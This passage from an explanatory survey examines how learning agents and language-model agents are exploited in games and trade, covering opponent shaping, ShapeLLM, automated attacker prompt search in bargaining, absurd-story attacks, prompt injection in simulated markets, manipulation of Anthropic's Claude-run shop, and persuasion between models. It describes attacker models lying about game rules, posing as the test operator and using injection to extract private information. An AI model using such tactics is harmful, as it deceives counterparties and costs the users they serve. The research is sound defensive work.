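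But a learner can be impossible to manipulate in this sense and still get a very bad deal. In the earlier example, the buyer values an item at 100 and the usual price is 85. If a seller demands 99 every time, any no-regret learner will learn to pay 99, because a gain of 1 is better than nothing. The buyer then has no regret and no swap regret, but gains 14 less than it would from an ordinary seller. The cap stops the planner from profiting by changing its behaviour over time, but not from committing to harsh terms. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) concludes that if both sides use no-swap-regret learning, either can secure its commitment value by abandoning that method, so one of them will often have a reason to switch.

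No-regret learners resist extortion in the prisoner's dilemma because they defect almost all the time. Regret compares options while holding the other player's moves fixed, and defecting then always earns more, so a learner that picks a move each round and has no regret must almost always defect. An extorter gets nothing from it beyond the 1 point both players get from defecting. This also makes the learner a poor partner, since it gets 1 point a round from a tit-for-tat player who would have given it 3. Extortion works on targets that recognise that cooperating now will affect how the other player treats them later, and mutual cooperation depends on the same recognition.

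The cap can also take many rounds to become useful. Hartline gives an example in which the learner loses only a tiny amount, $\epsilon$, by choosing the option that the planner wants. If the learner's average swap regret is $r$, the planner can earn up to $r/\epsilon$ a round above its commitment value of 0. With $\epsilon$ = 0.01, a swap regret of 0.005 could earn the planner 0.5 a round. For a learner with three options and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline's bound guarantees an average swap regret below 0.01 only after about 130,000 rounds. Learners may do better than their guarantee, but a buyer that meets each seller a few dozen times can't rely on the guarantee.

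No-swap-regret learning isn't enough to prevent manipulation in games where players have private information or move in sequence. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) defines a stronger measure, *profile swap regret*, for a broad class called polytope games. It proves that an agent is non-manipulable in these games if and only if it keeps this measure low, and gives an efficient algorithm for doing so.

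Several learners facing one planner are harder to protect. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, imagine sellers using pricing algorithms on a marketplace whose owner wants to profit from them. Even if no seller has swap regret, the owner may be able to manipulate them jointly. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this if all the sellers adopt them, but each round requires computing a Nash equilibrium among the sellers. They also prove that no method that runs in a reasonable time can prevent joint manipulation in every game, unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false.

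### Opponent shaping

A planner in these results bases its strategy on a known property of the learner. *Opponent shaping* methods instead train an agent to influence how another agent learns. Suppose the owner of a buying agent retrains it each week on its latest purchase. A seller who accepts its bid of 80 makes a profit of 20. If refusing loses the seller that profit but leads the retrained agent to bid 0.5 more in each of the next 52 weeks, the seller gains 26 in later sales, which is more than the 20 it gave up. A seller trained by ordinary learning would accept the bid, because it treats the buyer's behavior as fixed.

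Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method of this kind called LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy parameters, $\theta^1$, to raise its expected payoff, $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$, given the other agent's current parameters $\theta^2$. LOLA instead tries to raise

$$V^1(\theta^1,\, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

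where $\Delta\theta^2$ is the step that the other agent will take to improve its own payoff, and $\eta$ is the size of that step. The step depends on $\theta^1$, so LOLA can calculate how a change in its own policy would alter what the other agent learns. This adds a term to its update that multiplies two effects: how much the other agent's change would help the LOLA agent, and how strongly the LOLA agent can influence that change.

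In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners usually end up defecting, while two LOLA agents learn something close to tit-for-tat and cooperate. When a LOLA agent plays an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent earns more. LOLA also had the highest average score in a tournament of learning algorithms on this game.

The method depends heavily on its assumptions about the target. *COLA* (2022) explains that LOLA assumes the other agent is an ordinary learner, so its prediction is wrong if the other agent is anything else, including another LOLA agent. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to agents that act on the expectation that their opponents will comply. LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead, so the seller in the example would count 0.5 of the 26 and accept the bid. The computation it requires grows with the square of the number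 of parameters, which Piche and colleagues consider impractical for language models. As a defence, they use Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that requires less computation.

Later *model-free* methods don't need a formula for how the target learns. They treat a series of games, between which the target updates, as one long game and train the shaper on its total score. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes two existing methods of this kind. In M-FOS, one part of the agent plays while another chooses how it should play. SHAPER combines the two parts in a single recurrent network, whose memory carries over from one game to the next.

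### ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models under the name ShapeLLM. Both the shaper and the target were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters, and each move was a single token such as "C" or "D". A trial consisted of five consecutive 20-round games, with five such sequences running in parallel. Training updated the target's weights after each game to increase its own score, but updated the shaper's weights only after the whole trial, to increase its total score over all the games. The target's input included only the previous round's moves, while the shaper's also included a running count of every outcome in the trial.

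After training, each pair played 100 games. These are the average scores per round over five training runs, with ten for the ordinary learners in chicken:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the target did much worse than under Press and Dyson's extortion, getting less than the 1 point a round that it could have guaranteed itself by defecting. These scores imply that a player who defected while the other cooperated earned about 4 points, not 5, so the shaper earned nearly the maximum. With that payoff, a zero-determinant extorter could approach only 3.67 points a round. The shaper sharply reduced its cooperation early in training, held it steady for a while to keep the target cooperating,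 and then slowly reduced it further.

In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The shaper ended up winning nearly every round while playing heads and tails about equally often. Against that even split, the target would have broken even by always choosing heads, so its regret was about 1 per round. A no-regret learner couldn't keep losing at that rate, so the result shows a weakness in how this target learned, which other learners need not share.

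In chicken, each player can swerve or go straight, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Two ordinary learners always settled into a pattern where one swerved and the other went straight, but which of them swerved varied between runs. The shaper made the target swerve in every run. The target scored about 1, the same as the swerving player in a pair of ordinary learners, so it was worse off only because it never got to be the player who went straight.

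The shaper did equally well against targets with different initial tendencies. In the prisoner's dilemma, it scored between 3.95 and 3.99 whether the target initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave an ordinary learner a summary of the current game, but this information alone wasn't enough for it to shape the other player.

Shaping can also help the target. In the stag hunt, players do best if they both choose stag, but choosing hare is safer. Two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, because most runs settled on hare. When a shaper played the target, both averaged 3.96. The researchers also changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it did best under mutual cooperation, and the target's average rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

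These experiments show that one language model can learn to exploit the training of another, but they are weaker evidence about agents in commercial use. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested one small model, in games with two options and no conversation. The shaper was also the target's only partner, so it controlled all the experience the target learned from. A seller whose deals make up 1% of a buying agent's training data would have much less influence, unless many sellers used the same tactic.

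### Adaptation within one conversation

LOLA and ShapeLLM exploit changes to the target's parameters, so they can't work this way on an agent whose weights stay fixed. But such an agent may still adapt to what happened earlier in a conversation, and this adaptation can be exploitable too.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested this with small sequence models, which predict what comes next in a series of moves but are not language models. They trained an agent to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against randomly chosen simple strategies. The agent wasn't told which strategy it faced, so it learned to work this out from the early rounds and switch to a good response. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit the first agent's tendency to adapt, extorting it into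 cooperating on unfair terms.

A target that adapts without changing its weights is still a fixed policy to an attacker, because its response to any given history of moves never changes. The attacker can therefore use the earlier methods of searching for a best response and practise on a copy. If the target starts each conversation with an empty memory, the damage also stays within one conversation, whereas a target whose weights have changed keeps its new habits when it deals with everyone else.

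The regret results can apply whether the learning takes place in a bidding program's stored totals or a neural network's weights, as long as the learner keeps updating its choices over many rounds. A zero-determinant strategy enforces a linear relation between the scores against any target, even one that never learns, but the extorter profits only if the target cooperates.

Weis and colleagues also trained two extorters against each other. Two fixed extorters of Press and Dyson's kind would have ended up with 1 point each, but these agents kept learning, and their attempts to extort each other pushed both towards cooperation. Agents trained from the start against a mixture of other learners and simple strategies also came to cooperate. When the researchers removed the simple strategies from training, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents defected instead. The tendency to adapt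 that made the frozen agent exploitable thus helped produce cooperation when both sides could learn.

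## How much do language-model agents lose in games and trade?

A language-model agent can lose money just by being predictable. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, the safest policy is to choose at random. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models and found that they usually settle on one option, even though they draw each word at random from a set of likely candidates. An opponent who has seen a few of their choices can therefore often guess the next one.

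### Predictable choices

Foster's game is a lopsided version of matching pennies. The row player does better when the two choices match, and the column player does better when they differ. With a base prize of 10 dollars, the payoffs are as follows, with Row's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 10k, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

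The multiplier $k$ is 2, 4 or 8, so Row's prize for matching on Top is 20, 40 or 80. In equilibrium, each player's mix makes the other player's two options equally good. If Row plays Top with probability $p$, Column expects $10p + 20(1-p)$ from Left and $20p + 10(1-p)$ from Right. These are equal only when $p = 1/2$, whatever $k$ is. The same calculation for Row shows that Column should play Left with probability $1/k$. A bigger prize for Row should therefore change Column's play but not Row's.

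Three of the models are open-weight (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). When Foster let them reason before answering, all six favored the bigger prize. At $k = 8$, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, and 96% of people in an earlier laboratory experiment did the same. A column player who expects this can play Right every time and average nearly 20, compared with 15 in equilibrium. The row player then gets about 10 instead of 18.75.

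In all 28 replies that Foster read from Gemma and Qwen, the model worked out the equilibrium mix but then argued for picking one of the two actions. The models also failed to randomize when Foster gave them the probabilities, asking them to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. Whenever the two probabilities differed, Gemma and Qwen each chose the likelier letter in all 3,840 of their replies, even when the other letter should have come up a third of the time. When the split was even and the models were shown their earlier choices, five of the six mostly alternated between the letters, which is also easy to predict.

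Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number, which they could use or ignore. With the tool, all six came close to the stated probabilities. In the game, their results varied more:

| Model | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool | Decisions using the tool at k = 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 85% |
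| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% | 7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 94% |

The gains are percentages of what the opponent would earn in equilibrium. Foster measured them by randomly splitting the replies to each prompt into two halves, choosing the opponent's best action from one half, and calculating what that action earned against the other. Using the same replies for both steps would have exaggerated the gains. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin come out uneven about three times in four. An opponent who bet on the more common side would seem to profit from those tosses but would gain nothing on average from the next ten. The split also explains why Haiku's figure can be slightly negative, even though a true best response in this game never earns less than the equilibrium payoff.

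When Haiku and Luna had the tool, the opponent's gains against them were too small to distinguish from zero. But the samples were small, and an opponent who knew Haiku's exact probabilities might still gain up to 14%. Gemma rarely used the tool once the prize was large. Nemotron used it often but aimed for the wrong probabilities. As Column at $k = 8$, it chose Left in 31% of replies, whereas equilibrium play requires 12.5%.

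These percentages measure the opponent's profit, which can differ from the target's loss. Suppose Column plays Left half the time at $k = 8$. Row can then play Top and average 45, 140% more than its equilibrium payoff. Column still averages 15, the same as in equilibrium. Nemotron's 56% is therefore partly due to the large payoff available to its opponent. At $k = 2$, the two players' payoffs always add to 30, so the opponent's gain equals the target's loss.

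Foster's opponent is also unusually well informed, because it knows how the target responds to a particular wording of the prompt. As Row at $k = 2$, the models nearly always chose whichever option the prompt listed first. An opponent could use this habit to win nearly every round, but only if it knew the order. That knowledge is easier to get when many firms use the same model with the same prompt.

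### Attackers that learn from profit

Foster's opponents choose between two moves and never send a message. Counterparties in a negotiation can also talk, which gives an attacker many more ways to influence the target. Wang and colleagues searched for these in *Profit is the Red Team* (its lead author is not the Wang who attacked KataGo). They used four games in which the players could exchange messages:

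- In *ultimatum bargaining*, two players have up to ten turns to agree on how to split 100. Each has a cost of 30, and if they don't agree, both end up with 0.
- In a *first-price auction*, two bidders each value an item at 30 and submit one sealed bid. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid.
- In *bilateral trade*, the attacker tries to buy something worth 80 to it from a seller whose cost is 40.
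- In the *public-project game*, two players would each gain 70 from a project that costs 100. Each privately commits an amount, and both get their money back if the total falls short.

The attacker was always GPT-5.2, and the search changed only its prompt. In each of five rounds, the search generated three variants of every surviving prompt, tested them in games against the target, and kept the four that earned the attacker the most on average. It tried at most 60 candidates in total. The attacker then played 20 more games with the winning prompt and 20 with the original.

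With the original prompt, the attacker earned between 20 and 22 in ultimatum bargaining. An even split would have given each player 20, so the targets looked competent. These are the attacker's average earnings after the search:

| Target | Ultimatum | Auction | Trade | Public project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.0 | 29.2 | 60.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.5 | 20.5 | 48.8 | 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57.9 | 24.1 | 48.5 | 39.0 |
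| GLM-4.6 | 55.3 | 27.6 | 45.3 | 37.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 42.4 | 27.4 | 40.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1 | 16.8 | 36.8 | 31.3 |
| *Range before the search* | *20.3–22.0* | *4.5–14.5* | *17.9–29.1* | *14.5–21.0* |

In ultimatum bargaining, the surpluses from any deal must add up to 40. If the attacker's share is $u_A$ and the target's is $u_T$, then

$$s_A + s_T = (u_A - 30) + (u_T - 30) = 100 - 60 = 40.$$

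GPT-OSS-120B, which other researchers have also attacked using reinforcement learning, accepted 5 out of 100 even though its cost was 30. This left it with −25 and the attacker with 65. The attacker's result didn't vary across the 20 games, so the model appears to have accepted the same split every time. It did 25 worse than if it had refused, which would have left it with 0, and about 45 worse than it did against the ordinary version of the same counterparty.

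In the public-project game, GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 for a project worth 70 to it, while the attacker contributed nothing. In the auction, the attacker won against GPT-OSS-120B while paying less than 1 on average. The bids were sealed, so the attacker must have used the conversation beforehand to get it to bid almost nothing.

GPT-5.2 did better than most targets, but its ultimatum average understates how much it lost when it made a deal. Its average surplus was −13.1 and the attacker's was 39.1, which add up to 26 instead of the 40 expected if every game ended in a deal. If both figures come from the same 20 games, about 13 ended in a deal and 7 did not, and GPT-5.2 lost about 20 per deal, nearly as much as the weakest targets.

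The confidence intervals that Wang and colleagues report for the attacker's gains seem to be mislabelled. For GPT-OSS-120B in ultimatum bargaining, the gain is 44.5, but the interval runs from 65.0 to 65.0, which fits the attacker's earnings after the search. For GPT-5.2, the interval runs from 25.3 to 52.9, so the attacker's average of 39.1 is much less certain than the others.

Many of the winning tactics involved lies about the game. The attacker invented official procedures that required a quick acceptance, or claimed that the game displayed the two shares the wrong way round, so that a terrible offer seemed generous. It also claimed that it could contribute only a small amount. Some tactics were ordinary haggling, such as starting low and making small concessions.

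Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacker did not rely mainly on prompt injection. But in every game, at least one group of messages posed as instructions from whoever was running the test. Wang and colleagues don't report how much profit each tactic earned, so it is unclear how much came from targets bargaining badly and how much from targets obeying the wrong party. An agent's owner would need to know this because the two problems need different remedies.

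### Rules written from past losses

Wang and colleagues also used the attacks to improve the targets. They gave each target model transcripts of its worst games and asked it to summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules. They then added these rules to the target's prompt, without changing the model.

When the improved targets played ultimatum bargaining against the same attackers, all six earned a positive average surplus, which is better than walking away. GPT-OSS-120B rose from −25 to 7. GPT-5.2 had the best result, rising from −13.1 to 9.3, but this is still less than half of the 20 that each player gets from an even split. In the auctions, the attacker no longer earned 25 or more in any game.

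This test shows that the rules work against attacks the target has already suffered. An attacker that can search again may find an attack the rules don't cover, as retrained attackers did against repaired versions of KataGo. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence, without giving figures, that most of the improved targets also did well against a new search, while a minority needed further rounds of repair.

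Both comparisons also used a hostile counterparty, so a target could avoid all its losses by refusing every offer. The results therefore don't show whether the rules would make it reject good deals from honest sellers.

### Markets and absurd stories

An agent can also do badly in a market where nobody is attacking it. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and place orders. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer values an order at twice the average price of the items if it meets every requirement, and at nothing otherwise.

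With a perfect search tool, the best agents came close to the maximum total gain for customers. But they chose worse when the search returned more results. In the restaurant market, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 4% for GPT-4o. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were available. These losses come from the agents' poor choices, but businesses could learn to profit from the same habits.

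*Magentic Marketplace* also tested five handwritten manipulation tactics: invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors and two kinds of prompt injection. According to *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, May 2026), GPT-4o and two small open models were significantly vulnerable to prompt injection in those tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. Because a fixed list tests only attacks that people have thought of, Huang and colleagues set out to generate attacks that a person would be unlikely to try.

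Researchers gave a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles and asked for about 12 bargaining strategies inspired by each. This produced about 30,000 strategies, many of them absurd. In one, inspired by an article on neural networks, the buyer claimed that the mathematics of its payment software prevented it from paying more than 3 dollars. In others, buyers cited an imaginary coffee treaty or treated the goods as hostages.

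GPT-5 then used these strategies to buy coffee beans from a seller agent. The seller had ten beans and valued each at 4 dollars, while the buyer valued each at 8 dollars and had 30 dollars to spend. Any price between 4 and 8 would benefit both sides. Huang and colleagues counted a loss whenever the seller accepted less than 4 dollars a bean:

| Seller | Negotiations ending in a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
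| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

When GPT-5 played both sides without special strategies, neither side made a loss in 1,000 negotiations. The absurd stories therefore seem to have caused GPT-5's losses. Gemini's loss rate is so low that attributing its losses to the stories would require a separate comparison without them.

These rates are averages over a large pool of strategies, while exploitability depends on the best one. Suppose 150 of the 30,000 stories always work on GPT-5 and the rest never do. The average loss rate would be 0.5%, but a buyer who knew one of the 150 would win every time. The average would also be 0.5% if every story worked once in 200 attempts, and then no buyer could do much harm. To tell these cases apart, a tester could retry each of the most successful stories many times.

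Huang and colleagues suggest that absurd stories work because safety training covers only tactics that fool people. They report that the models handled familiar tactics well, including low opening offers and appeals to authority. But Wang and colleagues' attackers made large profits with those same tactics after adapting the wording to each target. A model that resists a standard appeal to authority may still give in to one refined against it. The two studies used mostly different targets, so they don't show whether absurd stories or familiar tactics work better.

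### Bad deals with ordinary counterparties

Huang and colleagues promised a follow-up measuring whether agents can resist such attacks. Five days later, Microsoft Research published *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a benchmark that appears to be this follow-up. It includes absurd tactics of the same kind, but its most striking result comes from ordinary negotiations.

The benchmark scores each deal by the share of the available value that the agent secured for its user. In the earlier example of a buyer who values an item at 100 and a seller whose cost is 60, paying 60 would score 1, paying 80 would score 0.5 and paying 100 would score 0. The tested buyers were GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They nearly always reached a deal, but their scores clustered around zero. Telling them to advocate firmly for the user helped GPT-5.4 the most, but raised its market score by only 0.12.

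The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash, so the same model kept nearly all the value when selling but gave nearly all of it away when buying. This suggests the seller's position mattered more than its skill. The seller always made the first offer, at a price above the buyer's limit. Microsoft Research reports that agents in Microsoft's earlier market also often accepted first offers, up to 93% of the time.

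Carelessness explains only some of the bad deals. The benchmark also checks whether an agent gathers information, makes counteroffers and concedes slowly. GPT-4.1 failed this check and got a poor price in 95% of its market tasks. The other three models passed it in about 90% of theirs, but still got a poor price.

Hostile counterparties made little difference to the market scores, which were already near the minimum. The score is also 0 for any price above the buyer's limit, so a buyer who exceeds the limit by paying 100 gets the same score as one who pays 110. Agents did better at scheduling meetings, where hostile counterparties substantially lowered the scores of three of the four models.

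Agents might get poor deals because they don't understand what the other side wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated car sales covering ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. Both sides ran on Qwen3-235B. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

The informed agents understood the lists. Halfway through a negotiation, informed buyers had correctly identified more than 70% of what mattered most to the seller. They rarely benefited from knowing it:

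| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

A deal scores 0 if it is only as good for the agent as walking away, and 1 if it is the agent's ideal deal. When only the seller was informed, the buyer's score rose and the seller's fell. The seller's fall could be due to chance, but the results suggest that the information helped the seller little, if at all. Sellers tended to use it to please the buyer and got little in return. For example, sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior received almost the same price as those who didn't.

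The final price was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price, but it closely followed the first price mentioned. Cosentino and colleagues didn't assign opening prices at random, so the correlation doesn't prove that the opening price caused the final one. If opening prices do influence final prices, a seller could exploit such an agent by starting high. Making both sides state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return didn't help. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% without making the deals more efficient.

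Buyers did better than sellers in these car sales, but buyers in Microsoft's benchmark got almost nothing. Language models therefore aren't consistently weaker in either role. Which side concedes more seems to depend on how the negotiation starts and what each side must trade off.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes weak negotiating to the training that makes chat assistants helpful and agreeable. It reports that leading models may reveal private information unprompted and often give up a contested position after little resistance. The researchers then trained a small model, with four billion parameters, to negotiate. As a buyer, it opened below its target price 78% of the time, compared with 3% before training. A version that combined what separate models had learned on six tasks had an average score of 0.627, slightly above GPT-5.2's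 0.613. Good bargaining evidently doesn't require a very large model, but this average doesn't show how the trained model would do against an attacker that had practised on it.

Agents look stronger in other studies of ordinary bargaining. *PieArena* (2026), a large benchmark in which models negotiate against one another, reports that leading agents negotiate at MBA level. An agent this skilled can still have a weakness that ordinary opponents don't look for. In a negotiation tournament that MIT Sloan described in 2026, one of the agents that won the most value used prompt injection to try to make its counterparts reveal private information. Curhan, one of the researchers, said that AI negotiators "can be exploited in ways humans cannot be exploited."

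### Shops run by Claude

Claude, Anthropic's language model, has also dealt with real customers who tried to take advantage of it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office where, in the first phase, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers. The shop lost money over time, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

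The second phase used newer models and better tools. The shopkeeper agent could now always see what it had paid for an item, had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and could collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to these procedures. Anthropic had also added a second agent as chief executive to enforce discipline, but this agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

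Employees could still manipulate the improved shop. One claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the organisation had voted on a name for the chief executive. The shopkeeper believed this and announced that a human employee had become the actual chief executive. Employees also tried to buy gold bars below their market value. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the model to be helpful, and Hua and colleagues give the same explanation.

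Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test both versions in their newsroom. Huang and colleagues recount that reporters showed fabricated official documents to the agent and claimed to need a PlayStation for marketing. Wilkins reported in Futurism that the shop ended up offering its whole stock for free and that the team stopped the trial after three weeks. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), puts the losses at more than 1,000 dollars. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes a later experiment in which the company moved from shops to a marketplace.

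These trials show that people can find expensive weaknesses by talking to an agent, without search software or a private copy to practise on. They don't provide a loss rate, because the accounts omit the number of failed attempts. The customers were also unusual, since many were colleagues or reporters who had come to test the system. An ordinary office would probably have fewer such testers, although customers who wanted free goods might be more persistent.

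### Why the loss rates differ so much

GPT-5 lost money on 0.5% of its coffee sales, while its successor GPT-5.2 reached a deal in about 13 of 20 ultimatum games and lost about 20 per deal. The gap is partly due to how the attackers were chosen. Huang and colleagues wrote their stories before trying them on the seller and included the failures in their results. Wang and colleagues tested their prompts on the target and kept only the most profitable.

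How much an agent loses also depends on the game. To avoid a loss in the coffee market, a seller only has to compare the price with its cost. In ultimatum bargaining, it must subtract its cost from its share, and the attacker can lie about how the shares work. Wang and colleagues' trade game is closer to the coffee market, and GPT-5.2 did better in it. The attacker earned 36.8 of the 40 available, so if every game ended in a deal, GPT-5.2 sold something that cost it 40 for about 43 on average.

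That result also depends on what counts as a loss. By Huang and colleagues' standard, a sale at 43 is not a loss, even though GPT-5.2 gave up about 92% of the available surplus. Before the search, the attacker had earned only 17.9 in the same game. A seller that almost never sells below cost can therefore still be highly exploitable compared with how it does against an ordinary buyer.

A loss rate also leaves out the size of each loss. If GPT-5 had given away all ten beans every time it made a loss, it would have lost 40 dollars in one negotiation out of 200, an average of 20 cents per negotiation. GPT-OSS-120B lost 25 out of 100 in every ultimatum game. The owner of the GPT-5 agent might accept the risk in exchange for the other sales, at least until buyers learn which stories work. The owner of the GPT-OSS-120B agent would do better to refuse every deal with that attacker.

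The choice of model makes a large difference. Qwen3-4B made losses 34 times as often as GPT-5 when buyers used the same kinds of stories. But rankings from one game don't carry over reliably to another. Qwen3-32B was the second most exploitable of Wang and colleagues' six targets in ultimatum bargaining and the second least exploitable in the auction. Newer models may resist many of these attacks, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the prompt injections in Microsoft's market, but a tester would have to search for new attacks against them to show that they are less exploitable.

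## How readily does one language-model agent change another's decisions?

Language-model agents also interact without exchanging money, for example to arrange a meeting or plan research, and one agent can still change what another, the target, believes or does. Researchers usually measure the size of that change, the target's susceptibility, but not whether it leaves the target's user worse off. The simplest tests use only two agents, so the target has no majority to follow.

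### Telling a persuasive speaker from a pliable listener

A tester records the target's answer once without influence and again after another agent, the *influencer*, has argued with it. The tester should not take the second answer from the target's reply to the influencer, because a model may reject an argument in words even though its answer has shifted, as *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) points out. That paper instead asks a separate yes-or-no question after each turn and reads the answer from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". It keeps this exchange out of the conversation so that it can't affect later turns.

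Testing one influencer on one target can't separate the influencer's persuasiveness from the target's pliability. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a persuader's ability as the share of attempts that succeed and a listener's resistance as one minus that share, so both measures come from the same figure. Suppose influencer A changes target C's answer 60% of the time, and influencer B changes target D's answer 20% of the time. A may be more persuasive than B, or C may be more pliable than D. If B also succeeds 60% of the time against C, and A only 20% against D, the targets account for the whole difference.

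*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) therefore paired every influencer with every target. In the longer conversations, five models played both roles, which made 25 pairings. The influencer had to argue for a claim whatever its own view. Of the claims, 961 were about matters of opinion, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 were wrong answers to factual questions. The target rated its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support) throughout the conversation. For a given claim, each target started from the same message and rating whichever influencer it faced.

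If $s_0$ is the target's first rating and $s_T$ its last, the score for a conversation is

$$\text{change} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s_T - s_0}{5 - s_0} & \text{if } s_T \ge s_0 \text{ and } s_0 \ne 5 \\[2mm] \dfrac{s_T - s_0}{s_0 - 1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A target's susceptibility is its average score over all influencers, and an influencer's effectiveness is its average over all targets. Dividing each change by the largest possible change makes different starting points comparable, but it can give a target that strengthens its existing view a higher score than one that changes sides. A target that moves from 4 to 5 scores 1, while one that moves from 2 to 4 scores only 0.67. This could matter a lot on matters of opinion, where the models' first ratings clustered at 2 and 4. Counting reversals directly would show how often influence reverses a decision.

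When the influencer had only one chance to argue about a matter of opinion, Llama 3.3 70B was the most susceptible target, and GPT-4o was relatively resistant. In longer conversations about false claims, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were over 50% more resistant than the next most resistant target, but they were easier to persuade on matters of opinion. Bozdag and colleagues later added four models, including o4-mini, a small reasoning model. It was the least susceptible target and the most effective influencer.

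Persuasive ability varied less between models. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were about equally effective and did 30% better than Claude 3 Haiku. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) had also found that models differ far more in susceptibility than in persuasive ability. In its ambiguous moral dilemmas, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their chosen action in almost half of cases. Persuasion was largely ineffective in dilemmas with little ambiguity.

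A target's ratings can misstate what it has accepted. In one conversation, the influencer had to argue that swallowed watermelon seeds grow into watermelons in the stomach. Llama 3.3 70B ended by reporting complete support, but its message said only that the statement could be a useful teaching joke if the facts followed. Bozdag and colleagues looked for such cases with two multiple-choice checks. One asked the target for its stance on the claim, and the other asked the original factual question:

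| Target | Stance in the first check matched its rating | False answers it supported and also chose in the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% |

The last column presumably covers only conversations that ended with the target reporting support, since GPT-4o mini resisted too well to have adopted 78% of all the false answers. If so, in 22% to 36% of those conversations, the target did not choose the answer it had said it supported when it had to pick one.

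An unstable target can also seem to change its mind when nobody has influenced it. When the researchers asked each model to rate the claims five more times, Llama 3.1 8B's original rating matched its most common rating for only 16% of the claims, compared with 57% to 75% for the other four models. A better baseline for such a target is a neutral conversation of the same length.

### Arranging a meeting

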